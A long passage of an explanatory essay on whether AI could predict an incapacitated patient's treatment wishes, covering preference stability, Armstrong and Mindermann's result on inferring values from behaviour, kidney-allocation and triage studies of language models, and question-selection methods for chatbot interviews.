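However, at each interview roughly 70–90% of people rated each of the first five aims as important. An aim that nearly everyone endorses will look stable, but knowing it will not help a family much, because the son and the daughter already agree that their father would want to be comfortable. The decision about the ventilator depends on how much discomfort and dependence he would accept to live longer, and people's ratings of extending life were the least stable.

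Other research offers little support for the reply. Murali and colleagues found no difference between how often patients changed their goals and how often they changed their treatment choices. The forms in the default trials asked about the overall goal of care, and the pre-ticked box shifted the answers considerably, which should have been hard to do if goals are firm. The evidence is still limited, since *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found only four studies that had followed general goals.

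Even a stable goal may not settle a decision. In *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, a survey of dialysis patients, the most common answer was that they would value comfort if they became seriously ill, yet most said they would want life-prolonging treatment if they had to decide now. These answers are consistent if patients did not yet think of themselves as seriously ill. But someone would have to judge when a patient had become seriously ill, and a machine that had learned only the goal would have no information about what the patient counted as serious illness.

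### Lives that are hard to judge in advance

Even a firm answer can rest on a mistake about what a life would be like. People who become disabled often find life better than others expect. In *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues reported that 92% of a group of people with severe spinal cord injuries were glad to be alive, but only 18% of emergency staff thought they would be glad to be alive with such an injury. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed people with moderate to serious disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and just over half described their quality of life as good or excellent.

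Part of the explanation is that people adapt. They learn new ways of doing things and come to care more about what they can still do. People imagining the condition think mostly about what they would lose, and little about the ordinary parts of the day that would not change. The father may have made this error on his visits, when he saw his friend for an hour at a time and probably compared him with the man he used to be.

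These figures are a limited guide to what he would think. People who died, or who refused treatment because they dreaded disability, cannot answer surveys about living with it. Someone who calls their life "good" after an injury may be using a different standard than before the injury. Most people with spinal injuries are much younger than 81 and have more time to adapt. The surveys make it likely that healthy people are too pessimistic on average, but some people find their new lives unbearable.

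The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot avoid some of these errors by thinking harder. On the usual account of rational choice, people imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be for them and choose the best. Paul argues that some experiences prevent this for two reasons. First, people cannot know what these experiences are like without having them, just as someone who has only ever seen black and white cannot know what it is like to see red. Second, the experiences change what people care about, so even someone who could preview one perfectly would not know whether to judge it by their present preferences or by the ones it would produce. Her best-known example is having a first child, and severe disability could be another.

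An obvious response is to ask people who have been through it. If nine in ten people with a particular injury are glad to be alive, someone newly injured has good reason to expect to be glad too. Paul replies that someone who decides this way has given up deciding from their own point of view and is relying on a statistic about other people. Critics make a similar complaint about population predictors. But it is hard to see why deciding without this evidence would be more authentic. A man choosing for himself would be foolish to disregard what people in wheelchairs say about their lives, and he could still decide that he was probably an exception.

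Paul's argument is also weaker where people's reasons do not depend on what the experience is like. The father could object to a nursing home because the fees would use up the money he meant to leave his children, and he would not need to live there to know that. He might also know from long experience that he cannot bear having no privacy, though that is only one part of living there.

A machine that forecast how the father would feel after six months in a nursing home could correct a mistake he had made about living there. But it would be putting the preferences of his future self first, and followers of Dworkin and Dresser would disagree about whether it should. Even if he recovered, asking him might not settle which prediction had been right because, as Earp and colleagues note, patients changed by an illness may not give the answer they would have given before it.

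### What the person would want on reflection

One way to deal with mistakes and gaps is to aim at what the person would want if they knew the facts and had thought carefully. The philosopher Peter Railton developed this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and wants a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and situation and reasons without error, and asks what the second would want the first to want. The answer is clear fluids, which Railton takes as a guide to what is good for Lonnie. Because the adviser is still Lonnie, the standard comes from him and not from a doctor's idea of a good life.

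Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed something similar on a much larger scale in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an extremely powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where humanity's wishes, extended in this way, agreed. Only the extension of one person's wishes matters for the father. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help him would give him box B.

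Some medical decisions rest on factual mistakes. If the father had refused life in a wheelchair because he assumed it meant a nursing home, when he could live in his daughter's downstairs room, correcting the mistake would serve him without changing anything he cared about. A machine could help by listing the factual beliefs behind his remarks and checking them against his actual prospects.

The idea becomes much harder to apply when reflection would change the person's values. Railton's adviser has to know vividly what each possible life would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel doubted that one person could manage this. If the adviser lived through the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how he experienced the later ones. If he forgot each life before starting the next, he would eventually have to recall them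 all at once, and he may be able to react to that in more than one way.

A small calculation shows how much the order could matter. Suppose the father's leaning is a score, negative for stopping treatment and positive for continuing it. Meeting a contented man in a wheelchair would add 2, and thinking about his friend's decline would subtract 2. But like most people, he gives less weight to considerations that oppose his current leaning, so those change the score by only half as much.

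- If he meets the man in the wheelchair first, he moves to +2, and thinking about his friend then brings him down to +1. He would continue treatment.
- If he thinks about his friend first, he moves to −2, and the meeting then brings him up to −1. He would stop.

He considers the same facts both times but ends up on opposite sides. A designer could remove the bias by giving both considerations their full weight, but his final score would then be zero, which doesn't settle the question. In real reflection, it may be impossible to tell which changes of mind are biases and which are lessons, because someone moved by one experience may have good reason to see the next one differently.

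Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem. He called unpredictability in the extended wishes "spread", and wanted an AI to hold back when the spread was large. A predictor for patients could follow the same rule by working through the reflection in many different orders and answering only if nearly all of them led to the same conclusion. That would be sensible, but it would depend on the machine's account of how the father reacts to new considerations, and nobody could check that account against reflections he never had.

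Researchers can test smaller steps. Rubin, Buehler and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, randomly divided 199 seriously ill hospital patients into two groups. One group answered questions about life support at once, while keeping a five-digit number in mind to limit how much they could think about their answers. The other group waited at least a minute and explained each answer. The results were not what the researchers expected. About the same share of each group accepted each treatment (59% and 60% for a breathing tube, for example). When asked about their general approach to care, 45% of those who deliberated preferred the least intensive option, compared with 30% of those who answered at once, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

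Rubin and colleagues also asked patients to rate conditions such as needing constant care, and checked whether they refused treatments that would leave them in a condition they rated no better than death. They expected deliberation to bring choices closer to ratings. Among patients who rated needing constant care no better than death, 32% of those who deliberated still accepted a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) that would leave them needing it, compared with 10% of those who answered at once. These groups had only 25 and 21 people, so chance could explain the gap. A minute's thought is also far from full information. But the trial doesn't support the hope that a little reflection brings choices into line with values, and nobody has tested extended reflection.

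### What wavering does to an accuracy score

This affects how to read any claim that a machine is, say, 75% accurate. *Retest consistency* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. If people do not always give the same answer, even the best predictor cannot score 100%.

The limit is not simply equal to the retest consistency, though people often treat it as if it were. Suppose everyone answers a yes-or-no question in their usual way with probability *p*, independently each time. Two answers match if both are usual or both are unusual, so

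retest consistency = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If a person gives their usual answer with probability *p*, a perfect predictor would always choose that answer and be right with probability *p*. When *p* is 90%, people repeat their answers 82% of the time, but a predictor can be right at most 90% of the time.

But people do not all waver equally. Suppose that 64% of people never change their answer and the other 36% answer at random. Retest consistency is again 82%, because the steady people always match and half of the others match by luck. But the best possible score is now also 82%, since no one can predict a random answer better than chance. For any given retest consistency, the best possible score lies between the values these two cases give.

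| Retest consistency | Best possible score if everyone wavers equally | Best possible score if some never waver and the rest answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 68% | 80% | 68% |
| 58% | 70% | 58% |

Kim's estimate that people's treatment preferences are 60–80% reliable therefore doesn't necessarily limit the highest score anyone could confirm to 80%. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, that limit could be as high as 89%. The same calculation affects scores that researchers adjust by dividing a model's accuracy by people's retest consistency, like the 85% in the study of 1,052 interviews. If everyone wavered equally and repeated their answers 82% of the time, a perfect model would match 90% of their answers, and its adjusted score would be 90 ÷ 82, or 110%. An adjusted score is therefore not a percentage of the best possible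 result.

If the patients in the studies where relatives scored 68% would have repeated their answers 82% of the time, the relatives fell 14 to 22 percentage points short of the best possible score, rather than 32. That would leave a machine less room to improve on them.

Keswani and colleagues found that their models' error rates were 5–16% higher for people whose answers and ways of deciding were unstable than for people whose were stable. For the unstable group, the errors also grew over time. A predictor built from what the father wrote at 75 might therefore be less accurate about him at 81, and no one could tell how much less without having asked him again in between.

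Giving the same answer when asked again doesn't necessarily mean that a person has settled values. People may repeat an answer because they remember giving it, or because they signed whatever the form suggested and saw no reason to change it. Some people also change their answers after learning something, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that their values were unsettled.

A probability can also mean two things. Suppose a predictor gives a 60% chance that the father would refuse the ventilator. He may have had a firm view that the machine has too little evidence to identify, in which case more emails might raise the figure to 90% or lower it to 10%. Or his answer may have varied, so that he would have refused on six days out of ten, and more evidence would not improve the prediction. His children would need to know which it was, because they should keep looking through his papers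 only if he had a firm view.

People waver most on close questions, so a predictor's average score across easy and hard cases would overstate how well even a perfect machine could do on a close decision like the one about the father's ventilator.

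## Whether values can be inferred from choices and words

Suppose the father had a firm view about living in a wheelchair and a nursing home but never put it into words. His children, or a machine, would have to infer it from his choices and other things he said. Whether they could do so depends partly on *identifiability*, which means whether an unlimited amount of the available kinds of evidence would be enough to single out one account of a person's values. If two accounts fit everything he ever did and said, reading more of his emails will not show which is right.

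### Working back from a choice

Many methods for learning values from behaviour start from a simple model of choice. It gives each option a value to the person and assumes that people usually, though not always, pick the option with the higher value. For a choice between A and B:

probability of choosing A = e^(β × value of A) ÷ [e^(β × value of A) + e^(β × value of B)]

Here e is about 2.72, and β (beta) stands for how consistently the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost never pick the worse option. If the heart operation was worth one point more to the father than a quiet decline, he would choose it 73% of the time with a β of 1 and 95% of the time with a β of 3. The model also fits the finding that people waver most on close questions, because a small difference in value leaves the probability near 50%.

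A program can use the model and Bayes' theorem to infer a person's values from his choices. Suppose it starts by treating two possibilities as equally likely, that the father values the operation one point more than declining it and that he values it one point less. He accepts the operation. If β is 1, he had a 73% chance of accepting if he preferred the operation and a 27% chance if he preferred to decline, so the probability that he preferred it rises from 50% to 73%. If β is 3, it rises to 95%. The same choice is therefore stronger evidence of a man's preference when he chooses more consistently.

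We can't fully separate a person's values from β, which measures how reliably he follows them, by observing his choices, because the formula contains only their product. Doubling every value and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. A man with mild preferences who follows them carefully can therefore make the same choices as a man with strong preferences who follows them carelessly.

This matters little for a single patient's decision, since doubling every value does not change which option ranks highest. A program can also fix the scale by setting death at 0 and full recovery at 1, and measuring other outcomes against that gap. But nobody could tell from the choices alone whether the gap was larger for the father than for the man in the next bed. Advocates of personalised predictors want them to report the strength of a preference as well as its content, but choices reveal that strength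 only in combination with how consistently the person chooses.

### Two patients who refuse

A more serious problem arises when people act on mistaken beliefs. Ana and Ben are both offered a ventilator. To keep the sums short, suppose that ventilation leads either to recovery or to life with severe disability, and that refusing it leads to death. Death is worth 0 and recovery 1. Severe disability is worth *d*, which is negative for someone who considers it worse than death. If the chance of recovery is *p*, the expected value of accepting is

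*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

and a person who follows their values accepts when this is above zero.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Value of life with severe disability (*d*) | −0.5 | −3 |
| Actual chance of recovery | 40% | 40% |
| Chance the patient believes they have | 10% | 40% |
| Expected value of accepting, given that belief | −0.35 | −1.4 |
| Decision | Refuses | Refuses |
| Expected value at a 70% chance, correctly understood | 0.55 | −0.2 |
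| Decision at 70% | Accepts | Refuses |

Ana and Ben both refuse ventilation, and their medical records contain the same sentence. A year later both are unconscious, this time with a 70% chance of recovery. Following Ana's values now means ventilating her, while following Ben's means letting him die, but their earlier refusals don't reveal this difference. Ana would have accepted the first time if she had known that her chance of recovery was 40%, because the ventilator was worth 0.1 to her at those odds.

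A program that assumed everyone understood their odds would get Ana's values wrong. Suppose it starts with even odds that she has Ana's values or Ben's, and uses β = 2. After one refusal at 40%, it gives a 68% probability that she has Ben's values. If she refused three times because of the same misunderstanding, the probability would reach 90%. The program would become more confident in the wrong answer because it treats each repetition of her mistake as further evidence of what she wants.

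If the program knew she believed her chance was only 10%, one refusal would raise the probability to just 60%. Most people would refuse on those odds, so a refusal is weak evidence about the person.

Even a well-informed refusal shows only that *d* is below a certain level. Someone who understands that the chance is 40% refuses if *d* is below about −0.67. To predict the same person's decision at 70%, the family would need to know whether *d* is below about −2.33. A patient with a *d* of −1 would refuse at 40% and accept at 70% without making a mistake or changing their mind. So if the father had once turned down a ventilator, his children would need to know what he had thought his chances were and how much higher they would have had to be for him to accept.

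### Why unlimited behaviour is not enough

A machine could not learn Ana's values just by watching her, however long it watched. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone is not enough. Their paper is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of computer science that studies how to infer what an agent wants from how it acts.

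One analysis splits a person into two parts. The *reward function* is what the person values, and the *planner* is everything that turns those values into actions, including false beliefs, forgetfulness, shortcuts and biases. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, the analysis assumes that the machine is given what the person would do in every situation. The machine only has to divide that behaviour into values and planner.

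No unique division exists. For any values at all, there is some planner that would turn them into exactly the behaviour the machine observed. Three extreme accounts of the father illustrate this:

- He values nothing, and his actions are habits that serve no purpose.
- He values each thing he did at the moment he did it, and has never made a mistake.
- He values the opposite of each thing he did, and has failed every time.

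All three predict everything he would ever do, as does the account his family would give, but they differ completely on what would be good for him. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to add that a machine with no assumptions about the planner cannot act safely either. Whatever it does, some set of values compatible with the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

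When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule does not help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the father's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and the three extreme accounts need hardly anything more. A sensible account also has to specify how far each choice fell short of what he wanted, including how much his fear of hospitals affected him and in which circumstances. It is therefore probably longer, so the rule tends to favour the absurd accounts.

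Simplicity also fails to distinguish the correct account from one that reverses both the father's values and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of what he values. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour, and the reversed account is barely longer. If a man always sought treatment, a machine could not use simplicity to decide whether he wanted to live, or wanted to die but always chose against his own wishes.

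The proof shows that, in any reasonable programming language, the extreme accounts are among the simplest and a reversed account is about as simple as the one it reverses. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible account is more complicated than the extreme ones. In support, they point out that people from different cultures, and even one person on different occasions, disagree about which choices are irrational.

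The problem the theorem describes also arises between accounts that are both plausible, unlike the absurd accounts of the father. Take a third patient, Clare, who tends to accept ventilation when doctors state a chance of recovery above 50% and to refuse it below that. She may take their figures at face value and have a *d* of −1, or she may be a pessimist who mentally cuts every figure by a third and have a *d* of −0.5. At a stated chance *p*, the ventilator is worth 2*p* − 1 to her on the face-value account and half as much, *p* − 0.5, on the pessimist account. If the pessimist has twice the β, the two accounts give the same probability of acceptance at every stated chance, so even the way she wavers could not show which is right. Yet at a real chance of 40%, the ventilator is worth −0.2 to her if she takes figures at face value and +0.1 if she is a pessimist.

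The theorem matters less when a machine only has to predict whether Clare would say yes. It does not need to separate her values from her pessimism, because both explanations of her choices lead to the same prediction. A machine does need to separate them if it is meant to serve a patient's deeper values, as Earp and colleagues propose, or to work out what the patient would want if they understood the facts correctly. Correcting a patient's mistakes requires deciding what counts as a mistake, and the patient's behaviour does not determine that.

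### Assumptions about mistakes

Despite the theorem, a machine can still infer people's values if its designers build in assumptions about how people make mistakes. These assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*. They do not think the search for good ones is hopeless.

The choice model with β already contains such an assumption, namely that mistakes are random and people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This excludes a father who values the opposite of everything he does. But people also make systematic mistakes, as Ana did, and the model then misclassifies those mistakes as values.

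Designers can instead include particular errors in the model and estimate them together with the values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that does this for people who plan only a short way ahead or give too much weight to the immediate future. A medical version might allow for patients who underestimate their chance of recovery. This would help with Ana, but only because someone had anticipated her error. For Clare, it would need a further assumption about how common pessimists are.

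It may also be possible to learn about errors from cases where the values are known. Researchers could ask patients who have capacity what odds they think they face and compare the answers with their doctors' estimates. If the patients' figures were typically a third lower, a program could correct for the same error in an unconscious patient. That assumes this patient misjudges odds in the same way as the others, so the method again relies partly on guesses from populations, this time about the patient's errors.

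None of these methods shows whether the woman who refused drips because needles terrified her values avoiding needles, or whether her fear is an obstacle to getting what she values and so belongs in the planner. Earp and colleagues treat it as an obstacle, but that is a judgement about her that can't be inferred from her refusals.

### What reasons add

The easiest way to tell Ana from Ben is to ask them why they refused, and one sentence of explanation may be more informative than many further choices. If Ana had said that only one patient in ten recovers, her family would know that her refusal was based on a mistake. If Ben had said that nothing could make up for living like that, they would know to expect another refusal at better odds. Clare could say whether she trusts doctors' figures.

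Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls her opponent's bet with a very strong hand. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Both her values and her beliefs are reversed in the second case, so her action is the same, and only her reasoning distinguishes the two motives.

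Speech is not fully exempt from the theorem, because talking is also behaviour. A machine could in principle explain every sentence Ana says as habit or deception. Her words help only if the listener assumes that people mostly mean what they say about their beliefs. Families make this assumption constantly, and it is much safer than assuming that patients always understand their odds. But it can fail, as it did with Marchegiani's Alice, who kept repeating her church's teaching to relatives whose judgement she feared.

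People also don't always describe their own reasons accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people tend to overlook their own biases and that even the order of questions can change how they describe their values. A patient's stated beliefs about the odds are probably more useful than the patient's explanation of why they acted, since the family can check those beliefs against the medical facts.

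People agree reasonably often about each other's motives and mistakes, which suggests they share assumptions they never spell out. Language models learn from large amounts of text in which people explain and criticise one another's choices, so they may have picked up many of the same assumptions. That could make them better at inferring a person's values than a program that sees only a list of decisions. But the assumptions would be those most common in the text, and a patient from a different background might not share them.

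### Learning from choices about strangers

Testing whether a machine can copy one person's judgement is easier when that person can make many similar choices. A person cannot repeatedly make the decision to refuse a ventilator, so researchers have returned to the question of which of two patients should receive a single kidney.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues used the decisions of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. The patients differed in age, number of dependants and how much they drank. The researchers gave a language model 20 of one person's decisions and asked it to predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted two much simpler programs to the same 20 decisions. One was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The other was a small neural network, which learns how to weigh and combine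 the three features.

| Method | Accuracy without the person's decisions | Accuracy with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 54% |
| Average of all eight language models | 59% | 58% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82% |

Four of the eight language models improved with the examples and four got worse. Since guessing would be right half the time, they had learned very little about the individual. The neural network's 82% shows that 20 decisions contain enough information to do better, but the language models failed to use it.

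These models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest tested, had the largest gain, so the result may be out of date. It is still a reason for caution about the method that would be easiest to use at the bedside, which is to paste a record of the father's past decisions into a prompt and ask what he would choose now.

Fine-tuning worked better. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller language models on 30 decisions from each of the 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining ten. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. But they trained each model on everyone's decisions together, and the prompts described only the two patients and the task. The models are therefore population predictors, because they learned what people in the group tended to choose.

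A small neural network fitted to the same pooled decisions was also right 77% of the time, compared with 82% for the networks fitted to one person each. The decision tree did no better when fitted to individuals than to the group. The test questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that knowing the individual added perhaps five percentage points of accuracy. This gives some support to personalised prediction, though less than the 82% alone might suggest.

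The language models also handled indecision badly. In another version of the task, people could choose to flip a coin. Before fine-tuning, the models hardly ever chose this option, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information". After fine-tuning, they chose it more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. If the father had no settled answer about the ventilator, a model like this would probably still give his children a definite answer.

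The task was also much simpler than learning the father's values from his records. Three numbers described each patient, and the neural network only had to work out how one person combined them. Unlike that network, a language model can read an email about a nursing home, so developers might use one to identify the relevant features of a person's past decisions and a simpler program to weigh them. Even then, they would need many decisions to learn from, and the father's records contain one heart operation. Views about which stranger should get a kidney would not make up for the missing decisions, because a man could give every kidney to the younger patient and still want every treatment for himself.

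### What simple models leave out

A program can predict a person's choices with high accuracy without copying how that person thinks. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about their reasons as they made kidney allocation decisions. Many programs in this field use a *linear* model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The interviewees departed from this model in several ways.

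Half the participants used cut-offs or otherwise transformed the figures. One cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, because even one child losing a parent was terrible enough. A linear model would count the step from one dependant to two as much as the step from none to one. Someone could feel the same way about losing independence. If the father could not bear having anyone wash him, four visits a day from a carer would be little worse for him than one, and a model that subtracted a fixed amount for each visit would misjudge his preferences.

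How much a feature mattered to participants also depended on the other features. One participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. Two others cared about dependants only if the dependants or the patient were young. A linear model gives each feature the same weight regardless of the other features.

Ana and Ben's problem can also arise when nobody is mistaken, because people can share a preference for different reasons. Some participants counted heavy drinking or smoking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for being ill. Both groups would make the same choices about patients who were still drinking. But if a patient had been sober for ten years, those worried about the kidney would probably stop holding his past against him, while those who blamed him might not.

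While explaining themselves, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information might change their minds. People may fill in missing facts differently on different days, which would look like unstable values to a program given only their choices.

The interviews also show limits in how well people can describe their own values. Many said that assigning weights to features came closest to how they decided, but they could rank the features only roughly and not give exact weights. Some confused how they had decided with how they thought hospitals should decide. Keswani and colleagues learned more from the reasons people gave during a decision than from their later descriptions of their method. One participant objected to AI because "They don't think like me." Twenty people are enough to show that these patterns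 exist, but too few to show how common they are.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for the ways people simplify decisions. It first learns how a person simplifies each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a cut-off or giving less weight to each additional year. It then combines the simplified features into a choice. They report that it predicts kidney-allocation decisions at least as accurately as earlier models, and people can read the rules it learns.

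This is a more realistic set of assumptions about how people decide, and it partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann by using what psychologists know about mental shortcuts to narrow the range of possible planners. But it does not identify which shortcuts the person would defend. The method would learn the same rule, "any dependants count the same", whether it was a considered view, as it was for the participant who explained it, or a way of saving effort that someone would drop after a moment's thought. However, a researcher can show the rule to the person and ask whether they would defend it, which is much harder with a rule inside a large language model.

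### Triage in the manner of a particular person

Some military research tries to match a machine to a chosen human decision-maker. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds In the Moment, a programme that has studied *triage*, which means deciding whom to treat first when there is not enough help for everyone. Experienced medics can disagree about these decisions, so there is often no correct answer to train a machine on.

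Researchers in this field describe a decision-maker by a few attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios in which each answer is labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute. If a language model is told to act like someone who is very averse to risk, it passes by picking the answer labelled high in risk aversion. *ALIGN* (2025), a system that steers language models through their prompts, lists the six attributes in the set: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for the current patient, moral desert (giving weight to what people deserve) and utilitarianism. In one of its demonstrations, the more seriously injured patient is a thief. An unadjusted model treats him first because of his injuries, but a model set to give great weight to moral desert might not.

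The programme also produced a study outside triage, *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which compares how well language models and older kinds of AI match people's insurance decisions.

This approach avoids much of the problem of inference, because the researchers tell the machine what the person values. A good score shows that the machine can act on a description of someone, but not that it could have worked out that description by watching them. The scenarios also mostly test one attribute at a time, while in difficult decisions several conflict.

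Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the harder task of learning from a person's decisions. Kohane, a physician at Harvard, decided which patient a doctor should see first in each of 200 pairs of invented patients. Three leading language models of the time then judged the same pairs. He measured agreement with *kappa*, a score that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

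| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Pairs he found easy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Pairs he found hard | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

If half the decisions went each way, the scores for all pairs would mean the models agreed with Kohane about 58–62% of the time. On the hard pairs they did little better than chance. Kohane then tried to bring the models closer to his judgement, in one test by showing them 100 of his other decisions. The results varied greatly between models and methods, and some models that had done well beforehand did worse afterwards. A small change in the target, such as always putting patients with eye pain first, changed how the models ranked.

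One doctor's decisions are a narrow test, and Kohane might have answered some of the hard pairs differently a second time. The models are also two years old. But in both his study and that of Dickerson and colleagues, showing a language model examples of someone's decisions did not reliably get it to decide as that person would.

A triage system that works from a description of a person's values might do better for the father, if someone could supply the description. It could follow an instruction to put independence above survival, or one to put time with his grandchildren above both, but his son and daughter would disagree about which to write.

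## Whether conversation with a chatbot can supply the missing information

One sentence from Ana about her chances could have explained her refusal to her family, but someone would have had to ask her for it. In the L.A. Times in July 2026, the surgeon James N. Weinstein and the physician Ogan Gurel argued that AI cannot do this. They think the key response to a patient torn between treatments is "What matters most to you?", a question they say AI cannot address. One of their examples is a retired teacher who arrived frightened after an AI symptom checker favoured an invasive procedure for a heart rhythm problem. Conversation revealed that the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those aims better.

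A chatbot can ask the question, and one that researchers tested on emergency patients in 2026 used almost exactly those words. But Weinstein, who also works for the AI developer Microsoft, and Gurel put most weight on the conversation that follows, in which facts, values and trust come together. To replace that conversation, a chatbot would have to follow up vague answers well, and the answers would have to be the patient's own.

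### Choosing the next question

A patient may only have the energy for a few questions, so it matters which ones a chatbot asks. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) describe a way for a language model to choose them as it goes along:

1. The model writes several hypotheses about the person that fit the answers so far.
2. It drafts several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, a program estimates how the person would answer under each hypothesis, and calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty.
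4. The program asks the best question, discards any hypothesis that the answer contradicts, and starts again.

Suppose a chatbot is talking to someone who is equally likely to have Ana's values or Ben's. Both consider severe disability worse than death, but Ben considers it far worse. If the chatbot describes a ventilator that offers a 10% chance of recovery, both would refuse it, so the person's answer doesn't show whose values they have. At 70%, Ana would accept and Ben would refuse, so the answer does show this. It provides one *bit*, the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

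Real answers are less reliable, and the calculation allows for this:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the program already knew the person's values

If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the program still has a full bit of uncertainty about how the person will answer the 70% question. But 0.47 bits of that is noise, which would remain even if it knew the person's values, so the answer provides only about 0.53 bits of information about those values. Subtracting the noise also stops the program from wasting questions. Choudhury and colleagues give an example from a game of guessing a celebrity's identity. It is hard to predict whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal, but it would be almost as hard if the program knew who the celebrity was, so asking would teach it almost nothing.

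People waver most when a choice is close, however, so they do not make mistakes at a fixed rate. The choice model with β = 2 allows for this, and using it changes which question is best.

| Chance of recovery in the question | No wrong answers | One answer in ten wrong | More wavering on close choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 40% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.23 bits |
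| 70% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.09 bits |

At 70%, Ben is close to indifferent, so his answer is weak evidence of his values. At 40%, he would almost certainly refuse, while Ana would accept about half the time, so an acceptance would be strong evidence of values like hers. Even the 10% question helps a little, because Ana would accept about a third of the time and Ben almost never. The designers therefore need an assumption about how people make mistakes before the program can choose its questions.

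Putting the odds in the question avoids the misunderstanding that led Ana to refuse in hospital, as long as she believes the odds. It would not help with Clare, who would answer the same way whether she trusted doctors' figures or discounted them. The chatbot would have to ask her something else, such as what she thinks her chances are when a doctor says 60%.

The method also distinguishes only between the hypotheses the program includes. If these covered only whether the father cared more about independence or a long life, the program could ask efficient questions and never learn that he would accept a nursing home where his grandchildren could visit. An open question about what he looks forward to might reveal this, though its expected information is much harder to calculate. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulation to study the related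 problem of how a model's tendencies in seeking information affect what it finds out. Two chatbots could interview the same man and record different things because they asked about different topics.

Language models are not naturally good at keeping their hypotheses consistent with what a person has already told them. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers and became confident too soon, and that both problems grew as the conversation went on. When they asked it to identify animals in a game of 20 Questions, it succeeded 45% of the time with ordinary prompting and 93% with their method. When they removed the step of their method that discards contradicted hypotheses, it succeeded only 25% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may keep better track, but a chatbot that forgot the father's earlier answers would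 be a poor interviewer even if it sounded sympathetic.

### Interviews with real people

In those tests, another language model played the person answering. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had already tried interviews with people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 interviewed many of their 388 participants for five minutes each about which online articles they would want to read, which email addresses a program should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the group, it asked about concrete cases or asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then used the interview or the paragraph to predict how the same person would judge new cases.

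The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and participants generally found the interviews no more demanding. On stealing bread, the topic closest to the values at stake in medicine, any advantage over the paragraphs was too small to distinguish from chance. Asking about specific cases may help because people can overlook exceptions when they write a general rule. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, a man who writes "no ventilators" in a directive may not have considered spending three days on one after an operation.

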